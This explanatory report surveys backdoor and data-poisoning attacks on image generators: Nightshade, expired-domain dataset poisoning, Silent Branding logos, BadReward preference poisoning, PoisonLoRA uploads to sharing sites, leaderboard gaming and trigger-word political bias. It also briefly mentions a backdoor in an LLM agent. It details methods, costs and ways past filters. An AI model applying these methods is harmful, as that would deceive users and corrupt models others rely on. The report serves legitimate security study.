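Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion models, mostly older versions. Zhai and colleagues attacked version 1.4, and Lin and colleagues attacked version 1.5. Two other groups, Lyu and colleagues and Chen, Jiang and colleagues, also tested SDXL, which has two text encoders, and their attacks succeeded nearly as often on it as on version 1.5.

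The most recent design in these experiments is Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer. In *Awakening the Hydra*, human judges put the attack's success rate at 98.8% on version 1.5, 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on 3.5. In an automatic evaluation based on CLIP, the rates were 96.2%, 91.4% and 89.8%. Both measures declined slightly from each model to the next.

That result concerns an attack that retrains the encoder and the denoiser, and it may not extend to direct edits. EvilEdit relies on matrices whose only input is the encoder's output, so a single calculation can redirect a word in every layer. In a transformer like version 3.5's, the text vectors change from layer to layer together with the image, so an attacker would have to calculate the edit for vectors that depend on the unfinished image. That may be possible, but EvilEdit's calculation doesn't cover it. None of the three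 2026 attacks, MasqLoRA, SemBD and Hydra, has a published test on FLUX, another widely used family of open transformer-based generators.

No comparable measurements exist for hosted generators such as OpenAI's GPT Image or Google's Gemini. Every attack described here requires write access to the weights, so an outsider could only insert a backdoor into these models through their training data.

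## Can poisoned data do it without access to the model?

An attacker without access to a model's weights may still be able to alter its training data. Developers collect captioned pictures from the web, and people who fine-tune models download datasets that strangers have shared. The attacker would only have to get altered examples into one of these collections. The obvious objection is that a few hundred altered pictures shouldn't make much difference among hundreds of millions.

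### Why a small number can be enough

A model learns what "dog" looks like mostly from pictures whose captions mention dogs or something closely related, so an attacker who wants to corrupt "dog" competes only with those pictures, not with the whole training set. The paper that introduced Nightshade, a tool artists use to poison their own work, calls this concept sparsity. It found that individual concepts appeared in a very small share of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, even counting related words.

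Suppose, for illustration, that a dataset has 100 million captioned pictures and 0.01% of the captions, or 10,000, mention a certain concept. If an attacker adds 1,000 altered pictures for that concept, they make up one in eleven of its pictures but only about 0.001% of the dataset. If the attacker adds 10,000, they equal the genuine ones in number but still make up only about 0.01% of the dataset.

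The same arithmetic makes trigger-free manipulation harder. If someone wants a logo in every image, whatever the prompt, their altered pictures are diluted among all 100 million, and 10,000 of them would make up one in ten thousand.

The effects of poisoning one concept are also hard to contain because concepts overlap. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) describes using poisoned data to make models produce unsafe images for harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The method worked, but it also affected prompts it hadn't targeted, mainly because their concepts were similar, and users could notice these side effects. Edits to the cross-attention matrices similarly disturb neighbouring words.

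### Nightshade

The Nightshade paper first tested a crude version of its attack, which pairs pictures with the wrong captions. Between 500 and 1,000 pairs were enough to corrupt what a model drew for a word such as "dog". But anyone can see that a cat captioned "dog" is mislabeled, and software that compares pictures with captions can reject it.

Nightshade hides the mismatch between picture and caption. It slightly changes the pixels of a genuine, correctly captioned picture of, for example, a dog. A person still sees a dog, but the generator's image encoder turns the picture into nearly the same numbers as a picture of a cat. The denoiser trains only on those numbers, so it learns to connect "dog" with something close to a cat. Nightshade is meant to protect artists by damaging the models of developers who take their work without permission. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025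 that people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, almost nine million times combined.

Jang and colleagues found the method unsuitable for covert influence. It alters every picture to imitate one fixed target, and a model trained on these pictures reproduces that target whatever else the prompt contains. A prompt for a dog playing in a pool produced the target cat and no pool. When they used many different cat pictures as targets, the genuine dog pictures in the training data outweighed the altered ones and the effect faded.

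More recent tests show that the poison still works on newer models. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested Nightshade as a baseline for their own attack when fine-tuning SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They tried six pairs of trigger and target, such as "CEO" and baldness. The target appeared in 44% to 94% of images, compared with 0% to 27% for the clean models. They measured only whether the target appeared, not whether the images still matched the rest of the prompt.

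The altered pixels have turned out to be easy to find. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, generated poisoned examples with publicly available tools, trained a detector on them, and used what it had learned to remove the alterations. The detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones, but it needs examples to train on, so this result covers only known tools. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, removed the alterations made by six other schemes without such preparation, using ordinary image-editing models and a short prompt to remove noise. They also point out that whoever protects a picture has only one chance, because nobody can update the copies already in circulation, and the same limit applies to an attacker who relies on invisible noise.

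### Getting altered pictures into a dataset

A poisoned picture has no effect unless a developer collects it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could make sure that happens. Large image datasets such as LAION-5B are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions in the list, but can look for addresses whose captions already mention the concept they want to poison.

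At 2023 prices, 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost no more than $60 a year. That share is about 41,000 pictures, about four times the 10,000 in the invented example.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they didn't poison anything. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

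They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training a new CLIP model on the result. In one version, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. In another, the attack made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. CLIP matches pictures with text, so these results don't show that 1,000 pictures would change what a generator draws.

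Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M. In an older dataset, CC3M, they found one, which belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the paper's recommended remedy, a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that no longer matches if the file changes. Three large web datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes. Strict checking also discards harmless pictures, because websites resize and re-encode them for innocent reasons. By April 2022, about 175 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably, and a hash check would reject all of them.

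Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets made from Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, processing them in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the published copy, even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. The attack would mainly affect language models, although some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

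### Silent Branding

Jang and colleagues assume an easier way to get poisoned data into training. Their attacker hides a logo in the pictures of an attractive dataset and uploads the dataset to a sharing site such as Hugging Face. A user who downloads it and fine-tunes a model on it gets a model that adds the logo to ordinary images. They present this as free advertising but note that a hate symbol could replace the logo.

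The attack builds on the researchers' experiment with a toy that appeared in every campfire scene. No caption mentioned the toy, so the model learned it as a general feature of pictures. A model can learn a logo the same way. People who personalise models run into the same effect by accident, when a background their captions didn't describe turns up in every new image.

Pasting the logo onto pictures at random isn't good enough, because it stands out like a watermark, both in the training pictures and in the model's output. Jang and colleagues wrote a program that blends it in, in three stages:

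1. It fine-tunes a separate generator on pictures of the logo, so that this generator can draw it.
2. It lets this generator alter each original picture slightly, over several rounds, until the logo emerges somewhere. A detector records where.
3. It goes back to the original picture and redraws only that area, in the picture's own style, and then sharpens the logo's details.

The captions stay unchanged. The logo's position depends on both the logo and the picture. On one tarot card, the NVIDIA logo became a crown, while other logos appeared on a chair. The program rejects pictures where the logo would be conspicuous, such as snowfields, and the team favoured visually busy pictures for the tests, both of which help the attacker.

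They tested two situations. In one, a user wants a generally better model and trains on 3,000 pictures from a public collection of Midjourney output. In the other, a user wants a particular style and trains on 78 tarot cards. Of the 14 logos used, eight were invented for the tests and six belonged to real companies or products that SDXL couldn't yet draw. The success rates are averages over the eight invented logos. For each model, they generated 100 images from new prompts that didn't mention a logo and counted those in which their detector found one.

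The table gives the results for SDXL and the Midjourney pictures. The last two columns are for a variant with a trigger. In one case a common phrase about image quality appeared only in the captions of poisoned pictures, and in the other the logo appeared only in pictures of backpacks.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Images with the logo, no trigger | Trigger: a phrase about quality | Trigger: "backpack" |
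|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Concept sparsity is visible here. Poisoning 5% of the pictures (150 of 3,000) with a trigger had as much effect as poisoning all of them without one. In the trigger-free column, the share of generated images with the logo is roughly half the share of poisoned pictures. Results for the tarot cards were similar, at 14.3%, 21.3% and 39.7% for the same three shares of poisoned pictures.

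For the attack to work, the person who picks the dataset must not notice the hidden logo. Jang and colleagues showed participants 25 poisoned pictures and 25 originals, one at a time, and warned them that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures. The participants rejected few of the poisoned pictures as manipulated, but easily spotted logos that had simply been pasted on. GPT-4o rejected slightly more of the poisoned pictures than the participants did, but it wrongly rejected originals at a similar rate.

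They also checked the detector by showing people a reference picture of the logo and generated images in which the detector had found it. People agreed with the detector 85% of the time, and so did GPT-4o. If that share holds in general, the 45% in the table should be about 38%, not counting any logos the detector missed.

The tampered model otherwise behaved almost normally. Its CLIP score was 0.313, against 0.314 for a model trained on the original pictures. The attack also worked on FLUX, though less often. When every picture was poisoned, the logo appeared in 23.9% of images after training on the Midjourney pictures and 33.9% after training on the tarot cards.

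A logo can spread to other models when people share the images. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned another model on a poisoned model's output, and it also drew the logo. The effect was about the same as training on a dataset with that share of poisoned pictures. Based on the figures in the table, the logo should become about half as common with each new model trained this way.

### Poisons with accurate captions

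Silent Branding leaves captions alone because it doesn't need a trigger. An attacker who wants one usually has to supply pictures with mismatched captions, which filters look for. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, proposes a way to avoid the mismatch. The attacker adds nearly invisible noise to the picture and rewrites the caption with synonyms and a different sentence structure, so that it still describes the picture correctly. The combination of wording and structure is the trigger. The attacker has to control both the pictures and their captions. In the paper's tests, the attack often succeeded, left the model useful and got past defences including commercial content filters.

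The paper calls this the first clean-label backdoor for image generators, meaning that the pictures and captions agree. Duan and colleagues already count Nightshade and SilentBadDiffusion as clean-label attacks. SilentBadDiffusion scatters pieces of a copyrighted picture across many training examples so that the right prompt reassembles them. So the paper's claim to be first depends on how narrowly one defines a backdoor.

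### Poisoning the captions through the picture

Many developers now use a vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and produces text, to write a detailed caption for each picture instead of relying on the text that surrounds it on the web. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an attacker can exploit this step. Small changes to a picture can make the captioning model write a wrong caption, so the developer's own software produces the mismatched pair.

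The attacker needs to control only the picture. Fixed captions were the main restriction on the expired-domain attack, but if a developer downloads pictures from a domain the attacker has bought and then has a model write new captions, the attacker could influence both the pictures and the captions.

### Poisoning human preferences

Most recent generators go through another training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two images for the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then train the generator to produce more of what people prefer. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 well-known generators released since mid-2023 and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 used RLHF. Their attack, BadReward, poisons the comparisons.

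In one common form of RLHF, the comparisons first train a reward model r, which scores a picture x for a prompt p. Training minimises

L = −E log σ(r(p, x₊) − r(p, x₋))

where x₊ is the preferred picture, x₋ is the rejected one, σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all comparisons. The loss is low when preferred pictures score well above rejected ones. The generator then trains to get high scores. If the preferred pictures for "CEO" always show bald people, the reward model learns to score baldness highly for that word, and the generator learns to draw it. Other methods skip the reward model and train the generator on the comparisons directly, so the poison takes a shorter route.

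An attacker who controls the annotations can simply enter the preferences. In the more realistic version, the attacker submits pairs of pictures and independent annotators choose. Duan and colleagues then use a trick close to Nightshade's. They start from a good picture x_b that doesn't show the target, take another picture xₜ that does, and look for an x that makes

‖g(x) − g(xₜ)‖²

as small as possible while no pixel of x differs from x_b by more than a small fixed amount. g is the image encoder that the reward model is built on. Annotators see a good picture next to a visibly worse one and honestly prefer it, and the reward model takes in the target's features. The attacker has to be able to submit pictures to the annotation project and needs a copy of the encoder, which is often public. Duan and colleagues say openly that access to the annotation project is an assumption they can't verify.

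Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of a public set of about 44,900 comparisons, or roughly 900 pairs. They tested six combinations of trigger and target on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each with two training methods, and had three AI models judge the images by majority vote. In 22 of the 24 tests, the target appeared in 41% to 97% of images. In a human check that they describe as small, three annotators reviewed each of 120 poisoned pairs. The majority preferred the poisoned picture in 92% of pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious.

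Both failures involved drawing cats in a flat anime style with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the rates were 2% and 16%. The clean model never drew such a cat in 256 attempts. A reward can only strengthen what the generator already produces occasionally, which probably explains the 2% rate. Duan and colleagues suggest that the method without a reward model also depends on what the generator can draw.

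BadReward did better than two fine-tuning attacks, Nightshade and one by Naseh and colleagues, in 7 of 12 cases and tied with the stronger one in another. This counts whichever of the two RLHF methods worked better in each case. With the direct method alone, BadReward did better than both attacks in five cases.

### Poisoning a generator's image library

Some generators look up reference pictures in a library for each prompt and use them as a guide, which allows the model to be smaller. The library gives an attacker a target other than the training data. *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents BadRDM, an attack that adds a tiny share of harmful pictures to the library. It also retrains the retriever, the component that selects pictures for a prompt, so that a trigger makes it select the added pictures. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the attack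 succeeded 96.4% of the time with text prompts and 90.9% of the time with generators that take a category instead of a prompt.

BadRDM leaves the denoiser untouched, but it is only partly a data attack because an attacker who can replace the retriever already has considerable access. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) aims at the black-box case. Its attack, JOB, adds a small number of pictures of the target to the library and learns a trigger to go with them.

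### Filtering, dilution and training from scratch

Filters that check one picture at a time do little against Silent Branding, because each picture looks normal. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several pictures at once, it often picked out the repeated logo, though not in every picture. They considered this check impractical for most users because of the computation it requires.

Dilution is a bigger problem for the attacker. The smallest poisoned share that Jang and colleagues tried without a trigger was 25%, which put the logo in about one image in ten. A user who mixes the poisoned dataset with clean pictures lowers that share, and Naseh and colleagues tested their own attack under this kind of dilution. In a dataset of 100 million pictures, a 25% share would be 25 million, while buying expired domains for $60 yields only a few tens of thousands. These figures suggest that an outsider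 is unlikely to get a logo into everything a large model draws, but has a much better chance of corrupting a single uncommon concept.

Later training can also weaken the effect of poisoned data. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on poisoned pictures until prompts about a joker produced pictures of Donald Trump. The effect steadily faded when they then trained the model with RLHF on clean comparisons. This is one example, but it suggests that a poison planted early has to survive every later stage of training. BadReward may have an advantage because it acts during RLHF, the last stage.

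The success rates for Silent Branding and BadReward all come from fine-tuning models that were already trained. In the Midjourney test, SDXL trained only on the same 3,000 pictures, going through them 20 times. A model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures sees each one far less often, among many more pictures. Carlini and colleagues' CLIP experiment did use a dataset of that size, and 1,000 poisoned pictures were enough, but CLIP matches pictures with text rather than generating them, and the aim was to change how it classified one picture.

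Outsiders can't tell which of these routes exist for the leading hosted generators. The survey by Duan and colleagues found no indication of whether the developers of four models, including GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, had used RLHF.

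## How would a tampered model reach ordinary users?

An attacker who has tampered with a model still has to get other people to use it. Unlike users of a hosted generator such as GPT Image, people who run open models choose their own model files, often made by strangers, so the attacker only has to upload one that they will choose.

### Where people get image models

Most users of open generators start with a base model that a company has trained and released, such as SDXL or FLUX. Other people fine-tune the base model and share the result as a complete model. Users then add LoRA files for a particular character, style or pose. Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib specialise in sharing these files, and also run them online for people who don't want to download anything. Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind.

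Hugging Face held 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Only a small share of them generate images. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,372 text-to-image models there in May 2025, with about 27.5 million downloads in a month.

Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, call Civitai the most active platform for open image models. They analysed over 230,000 of its models and more than 40 million images made by its users. RunPod, which rents computing power to Civitai, says on an undated page that the site trained over 868,000 LoRAs in one month. That is several times the number of models in the study, so most people who train a LoRA probably never publish it.

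Companies report similarly large figures for other sites. Liblib has more than 500,000 original models and handles about 5 million image requests a day, according to *单月收入暴涨3000%之后，演语科技的三重隐忧* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese business report on its parent company. PixAI (2026), a site for anime-style art, advertises more than 1.6 million LoRAs.

A single file can reach a large audience. Chen and colleagues list DreamShaper, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1.4 million downloads and 40.2 million images generated. They also list a LoRA that imitates oil painting, with 1.1 million downloads.

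Download pages give users little help in judging whether a file is safe. According to Chen and colleagues, people go by preview images, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect the weights. On PixAI, the person who trained a LoRA can supply its description, example images and suggested settings. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) treats a high download count as a sign that the community uses and trusts a model, and recommends looking at likes and test results as well. But it's possible that none of the people who downloaded a model ever tried the prompts that would reveal a backdoor.

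Many users then merge several LoRAs, or a LoRA and a full model, and upload the result under a new name. Suri and colleagues classed 62% of the text-to-image models on Hugging Face as derivatives of other models, but these received only 14% of the downloads, so most people there still download the originals. Derivatives' share of downloads is probably much higher on Civitai and Liblib, which people visit mainly for fine-tuned models and LoRAs.

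Copying also makes a bad file hard to withdraw. Wang, Xu and Lin's *Monet* (2026) tracked 23,947 image models, mostly for sexual images, whose descriptions openly advertised content that the hosting sites prohibit or restrict. The sites themselves had mirrored 40.8% of these models, and about 12% were still available after their original site had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that 63% of the sexual models 4chan users shared through one archive had disappeared from their original site at least once. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes users moving models to Hugging Face after Civitai had banned them. If someone found a backdoor in a popular LoRA, deleting the LoRA's page would not remove its copies or the merged models that contained it.

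### PoisonLoRA

Chen and colleagues designed the PoisonLoRA attack around these habits and presented it at the computer security conference CCS in November 2026. The attacker copies the function of a popular LoRA, hides something extra in the copy, and offers it for free.

The hidden part takes one of two forms. In concept hijacking, a common word in an ordinary user's prompt adds a logo or message that the user didn't ask for. In task injection, the LoRA contains a function that works only for someone who types a secret key. Chen and colleagues tested two scenarios of each form, using five LoRAs per scenario. Each range in the table runs from the least to the most successful of the five.

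| Scenario | What appears | Who sets it off | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A web address in the image | Ordinary users | 86% to 98% |
| Brand placement | A Nike logo on clothing | Ordinary users | 91% to 96% |
| Sexual content | Nude images | Someone with the key | 85% to 99% |
| Violent content | Bloody images | Someone with the key | 90% to 100% |

The experiments covered seven popular LoRAs and eight base models and generated more than 200,000 images. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. People then carefully rechecked the images it rejected but only skimmed the ones it accepted, which probably raises the measured success rates a little. Some of the brand results would have occurred without an attack. When prompted for sports clothing, unmodified DreamShaper drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of images, and the clean LoRAs did so in 4% to 11%.

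Of seven earlier attacks implemented in a LoRA with the same small amount of data, none succeeded more than 7.4% of the time. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that ordinary LoRA training barely plants a backdoor. For concept hijacking, PoisonLoRA instead trains a new LoRA to imitate the popular one while learning the hidden association, which takes 17 to 25 minutes. For task injection, it changes the key and value matrices directly, much as EvilEdit does, which takes about 17 seconds.

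The more distinctive part of the method is how it prepares for what users will do to the file. With a LoRA's weights written as D, the adapted model is W + αD. Suppose a user loads the file on a slightly different base model, W + u, and sets the strength to α + s. Then

(W + u) + (α + s)D = W + α(D + e), where e = (u + sD)/α

Any change the user makes to the base model or the LoRA's strength has the same effect as a change e to the LoRA's own weights. Merging in another LoRA has this effect too, because it adds to the base model's weights W. The attacker can't know e in advance, but can train the LoRA to keep working under the worst small change. Each training step first shifts the LoRA's weights in the direction that most harms the attack and the normal function, then calculates the correction from that point. This favours weights that still work nearly as well after small changes.

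The preparation has limits because e must be small. With one character LoRA, the logo appeared in 32% of images at half strength and 90% at full strength. When Chen and colleagues merged a phishing LoRA with a clean one at equal weight, the web address appeared in 97% of images if the prompt used both LoRAs' usual trigger words. When they gave the clean LoRA 1.5 times the weight, the rate fell to 72.8%, or to 21.8% if the prompt contained only the clean LoRA's trigger word.

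Chen and colleagues also merged a poisoned LoRA with one clean LoRA after another, to imitate a file passing through a community. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time after five rounds. They write "more than 5" rounds in their summary, but present results only up to five. They describe the merges as equal, which probably means they added the files together at full strength. If each merge had averaged the two files, the poisoned weights would have shrunk to 1/32 of their original size after five rounds, and an attack that works poorly at half strength could hardly have survived that. Adding LoRAs at full strength is realistic, but a user who averages them would weaken the backdoor quickly.

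### Tests on live platforms

Chen and colleagues also uploaded poisoned LoRAs to Civitai and Liblib and generated images with the sites' own online services. They tested only the brand and phishing scenarios there, since sexual and violent images would have broken the sites' rules. The files were private, so no other user could load them, and the team deleted them afterwards. The files passed both sites' standard checks, which cover images and duplicate uploads but not what the weights do.

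The attack worked about as well as it had in the laboratory. Its success rate was 94% to 100% on Civitai across four base models, including three that the LoRA had not been trained on, and 83% to 100% on Liblib across five base models.

The tampered LoRA activated by accident more often than the team's summary of a near-zero rate suggests. The web address never appeared without the hijacked word, but the logo did. With some samplers, the rules that remove noise at each step, the logo appeared in such images more often than with a clean LoRA, by 24 percentage points on Civitai and 27 on Liblib. A user who kept getting a brand logo in unrelated pictures might well complain.

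In an online study with over 1,200 responses, people rated how similar the styles of two images were, from 0 to 10. Pairs from the same clean LoRA scored 8.1 on average. Pairs with one image from a clean LoRA and one from its poisoned copy scored between 7.7 and 8.9 on Civitai, depending on the scenario and the base model. In a separate quality comparison, evaluators preferred the poisoned LoRA's images in 40% to 60% of pairs, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. Every pair in the similarity study showed a man playing soccer, so it provides little evidence about other subjects.

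The evidence is weakest on whether anyone would download a tampered file. Chen and colleagues publicly released harmless variants of popular LoRAs and saw more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. An unknown uploader can evidently attract initial downloads, but the team never released a poisoned file, and nobody outside the team merged one. The "virus-like" spread described in the paper is a plausible extrapolation from merges the researchers did themselves.

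All seven LoRAs were also made for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Among the LoRAs that *From Celebrities to Anyone* traced through 4chan, 35.9% were for SDXL and 29.5% for FLUX, so many of the LoRAs people now share are for models on which nobody has published a PoisonLoRA test.

Chen and colleagues reported the problem to Civitai and Liblib twice. Both acknowledged the reports without describing any plans to fix it.

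### Leaderboards as a shortcut

An attacker could reach more people by getting a tampered model onto a leaderboard. Some leaderboards rank models by their scores on a fixed test. Others rank them by votes from visitors, who choose the better of two images from unnamed models and see the names after voting. Suri and colleagues studied how an attacker could place a poisoned model high on either kind.

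If the test material is public, the attacker can train on it. On a voting leaderboard, the attacker has to recognise the poisoned model while its name is hidden, and then vote for it repeatedly. A backdoor makes the model easy to recognise, because the attacker can enter a prompt that contains the trigger, and whichever image shows the target almost certainly came from the poisoned model.

In an image test, researchers fine-tuned SDXL on 200 ordinary pictures and 300 pictures of boys in Nike T-shirts captioned without the brand name. They generated 20 images for each of 100 new prompts about boys. GPT-4o found the Nike logo in 96.9% of the images, compared with 0.9% before the fine-tuning.

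The team built their own leaderboard from existing models because no public one ranked image generators by a fixed test. They submitted nothing to a real leaderboard. On CLIP score, the poisoned model rose from sixth place to fourth, although none of the test material had been in its training data. It dropped slightly on image quality, as measured by FID. The poisoned pictures came from OpenAI's GPT Image 1, a stronger generator than SDXL, and learning from them may explain part of the improvement. In a simulated vote that included two versions of Midjourney, the team identified its own model every time.

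An attacker can easily recognise a model that puts a Nike shirt on nearly every boy, but other visitors could notice the same pattern. Following Naseh and colleagues' advice to keep the target well below 100% would make the model less conspicuous, but the attacker would then need more attempts to recognise it. Suri and colleagues didn't test this compromise or cast real votes. They relied on earlier research showing that coordinated voters can shift rankings.

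The route is also currently narrow for image models. Suri and colleagues examined 24 leaderboards, of which two covered image generators. Both were based on voting, and only one accepted submissions. Their evidence that little-known uploaders can attract large audiences comes from language models. In May 2025, an individual's compressed copy of a small Microsoft model received 304,000 downloads, nearly as many as the 316,000 for Microsoft's own version.

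### Has it happened?

Some model files and extensions contain program code that runs when the user loads them, so a downloaded model can harm its user in ways unrelated to the images it generates. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of tampering from changes to a model's weights. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code on a user's computer. The same year, an extension for ComfyUI, a popular program for running image generators, turned out to steal users' saved passwords.

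No one seems to have documented a trigger or bias planted in the weights of a publicly shared image model to deceive its users. Researchers built all the backdoors described so far, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset.

The record for language models is similar. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten neurons could make an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The company had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, agreed the finding justified preparation but said its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

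The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, mainly because hardly anyone is in a position to find one. Security software can record what malicious code does on a computer, such as reading files or opening a connection, but a planted logo looks like any other unexpected detail that image generators often produce.

Suppose a poisoned LoRA raised the share of sports pictures with a certain logo from 11%, the rate for one of Chen and colleagues' clean LoRAs, to 20%. A user who made ten such pictures would expect two logos instead of one. To tell the two rates apart reliably, the user would need a clean version for comparison and roughly 250 images from each. Even then, as Chen and colleagues point out, the uploader could claim that the logo was an accident. If the tampering took effect only with a secret key, ordinary users would see no sign of it, however many images they made.

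Researchers who survey the sharing sites wouldn't find such files either. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for harmful image models using 99 keywords and classified each candidate by its title, tags, description and demonstration images. This method suits models that advertise what they do, but a poisoned LoRA that claimed to imitate oil painting would either not come up in the search or be classified as harmless. The platforms' own checks have the same gap. According to the Microsoft researchers, inspecting the weights works reliably only when they can be compared with the original model's. Someone who has downloaded a merge of five LoRAs may not know what the originals were.

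Still, the lack of known cases is some evidence against widespread tampering, since a backdoor that often activated on common words in a model with tens of millions of generated images would probably have attracted attention by now. Attackers may also have little reason to hide forbidden material behind a secret trigger when the sites already host so much of it openly. The most popular model in Wang and colleagues' survey had more than 19 million downloads, and its description stated its purpose. The cases most likely to have escaped notice are small biases with common triggers and backdoors in files that few people use.

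## What political uses does this allow, and could they shift opinion?

A prompt specifies only a small part of a picture. "A president writing a letter" leaves the model to choose the president's age, sex, hair, clothes and office. An attacker who controls those choices can add a political slant without contradicting the prompt.

A formula makes the idea more exact. If y is the prompt and f is one way of filling in the details it leaves open, the probability of getting the picture x is

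P(x | y) = Σ P(x | f, y) · P(f | y)

where the sum runs over all the ways of filling in the details. P(f | y) is how often the model chooses each of them, and it is the only part the attacker needs to change. Every picture still shows a president writing a letter. A user who checks the picture against the prompt finds nothing wrong, and the CLIP score, which compares the same two things, barely moves. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats would fail both checks.

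### Two ordinary words as the trigger

Naseh and colleagues built their attack on these gaps. Their backdoored model draws a bald president in a red tie only when the prompt contains both "president" and "writing". To make the poisoned pictures, the attacker has GPT-4 write prompts that contain both trigger words and openly ask for the chosen look, then has Midjourney draw them. The attacker then deletes the look from the captions, so the caption for the bald president mentions only a president writing.

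Such a caption is incomplete but true, so filters that look for mismatched captions let it through. Naseh and colleagues discarded every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, the threshold LAION applied to its own dataset, and about 78% of their pairs passed.

Each backdoor required 400 poisoned pictures. The training data also included 400 ordinary pictures for each trigger word on its own, to teach the model to react only when both words appeared together. In 2024 the team estimated that the poisoned pictures cost $12.80 to $17.80, most of it for Midjourney. The final version of the paper, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), gives $10 to $15. The 2024 figure doesn't include the computer time for fine-tuning.

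The attacker has to generate these pictures because the web hardly contains any. In LAION-400M, the team found 1,005 captions with both "president" and "writing", and only one of those pictures showed a bald president in a red tie. The small number of such captions, an example of concept sparsity, also helps the attacker. The 400 poisoned pictures, if added to that dataset, would make up 28% of the pictures with both words in their captions, though nobody has trained a generator from scratch on such a mixture.

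Naseh and colleagues first tested each backdoor on a single prompt. With "a president writing a letter", 88.6% of 1,000 images showed the chosen look. This test is easy because the same short prompt leaves the same details unspecified every time. They then wrote 300 varied prompts for each backdoor, some of them long, and generated 20 images per prompt. The rate for the president backdoor fell to 64.6%, compared with 12.0% for the clean model.

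| Words in the prompt | Look the attacker chose | Model | Both words, tampered | Both words, clean | One word, tampered | One word, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, writing | Bald, red tie | SDXL | 64.6% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| President, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.2% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Professor, cinematic | A woman | SDXL | 68.5% | 8.6% | 48.8% | 15.3% |
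| Chinese, eating | An old person | SDXL | 68.8% | 43.9% | 36.2% | 27.6% |
| Doctor, reading | Dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2 | 80.8% | 18.2% | 32.6% | 13.2% |
| Einstein, writing | A top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.4% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 6.6% |

The 2024 paper describes the increase as four- to eightfold. That roughly holds for five rows, but the increase for the old Chinese person is only 1.6-fold because the clean model already drew old people often.

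Requiring two trigger words also works less well than intended. "Professor" alone produced a woman in 59.7% of the tampered model's images, against 14.7% for the clean model, so "cinematic" added little. Single words trigger the president backdoor much less often. "President" alone produced the bald man in the red tie in 18.6% of images, against 8.5% for the clean model, and "writing" alone did so in 1.0%.

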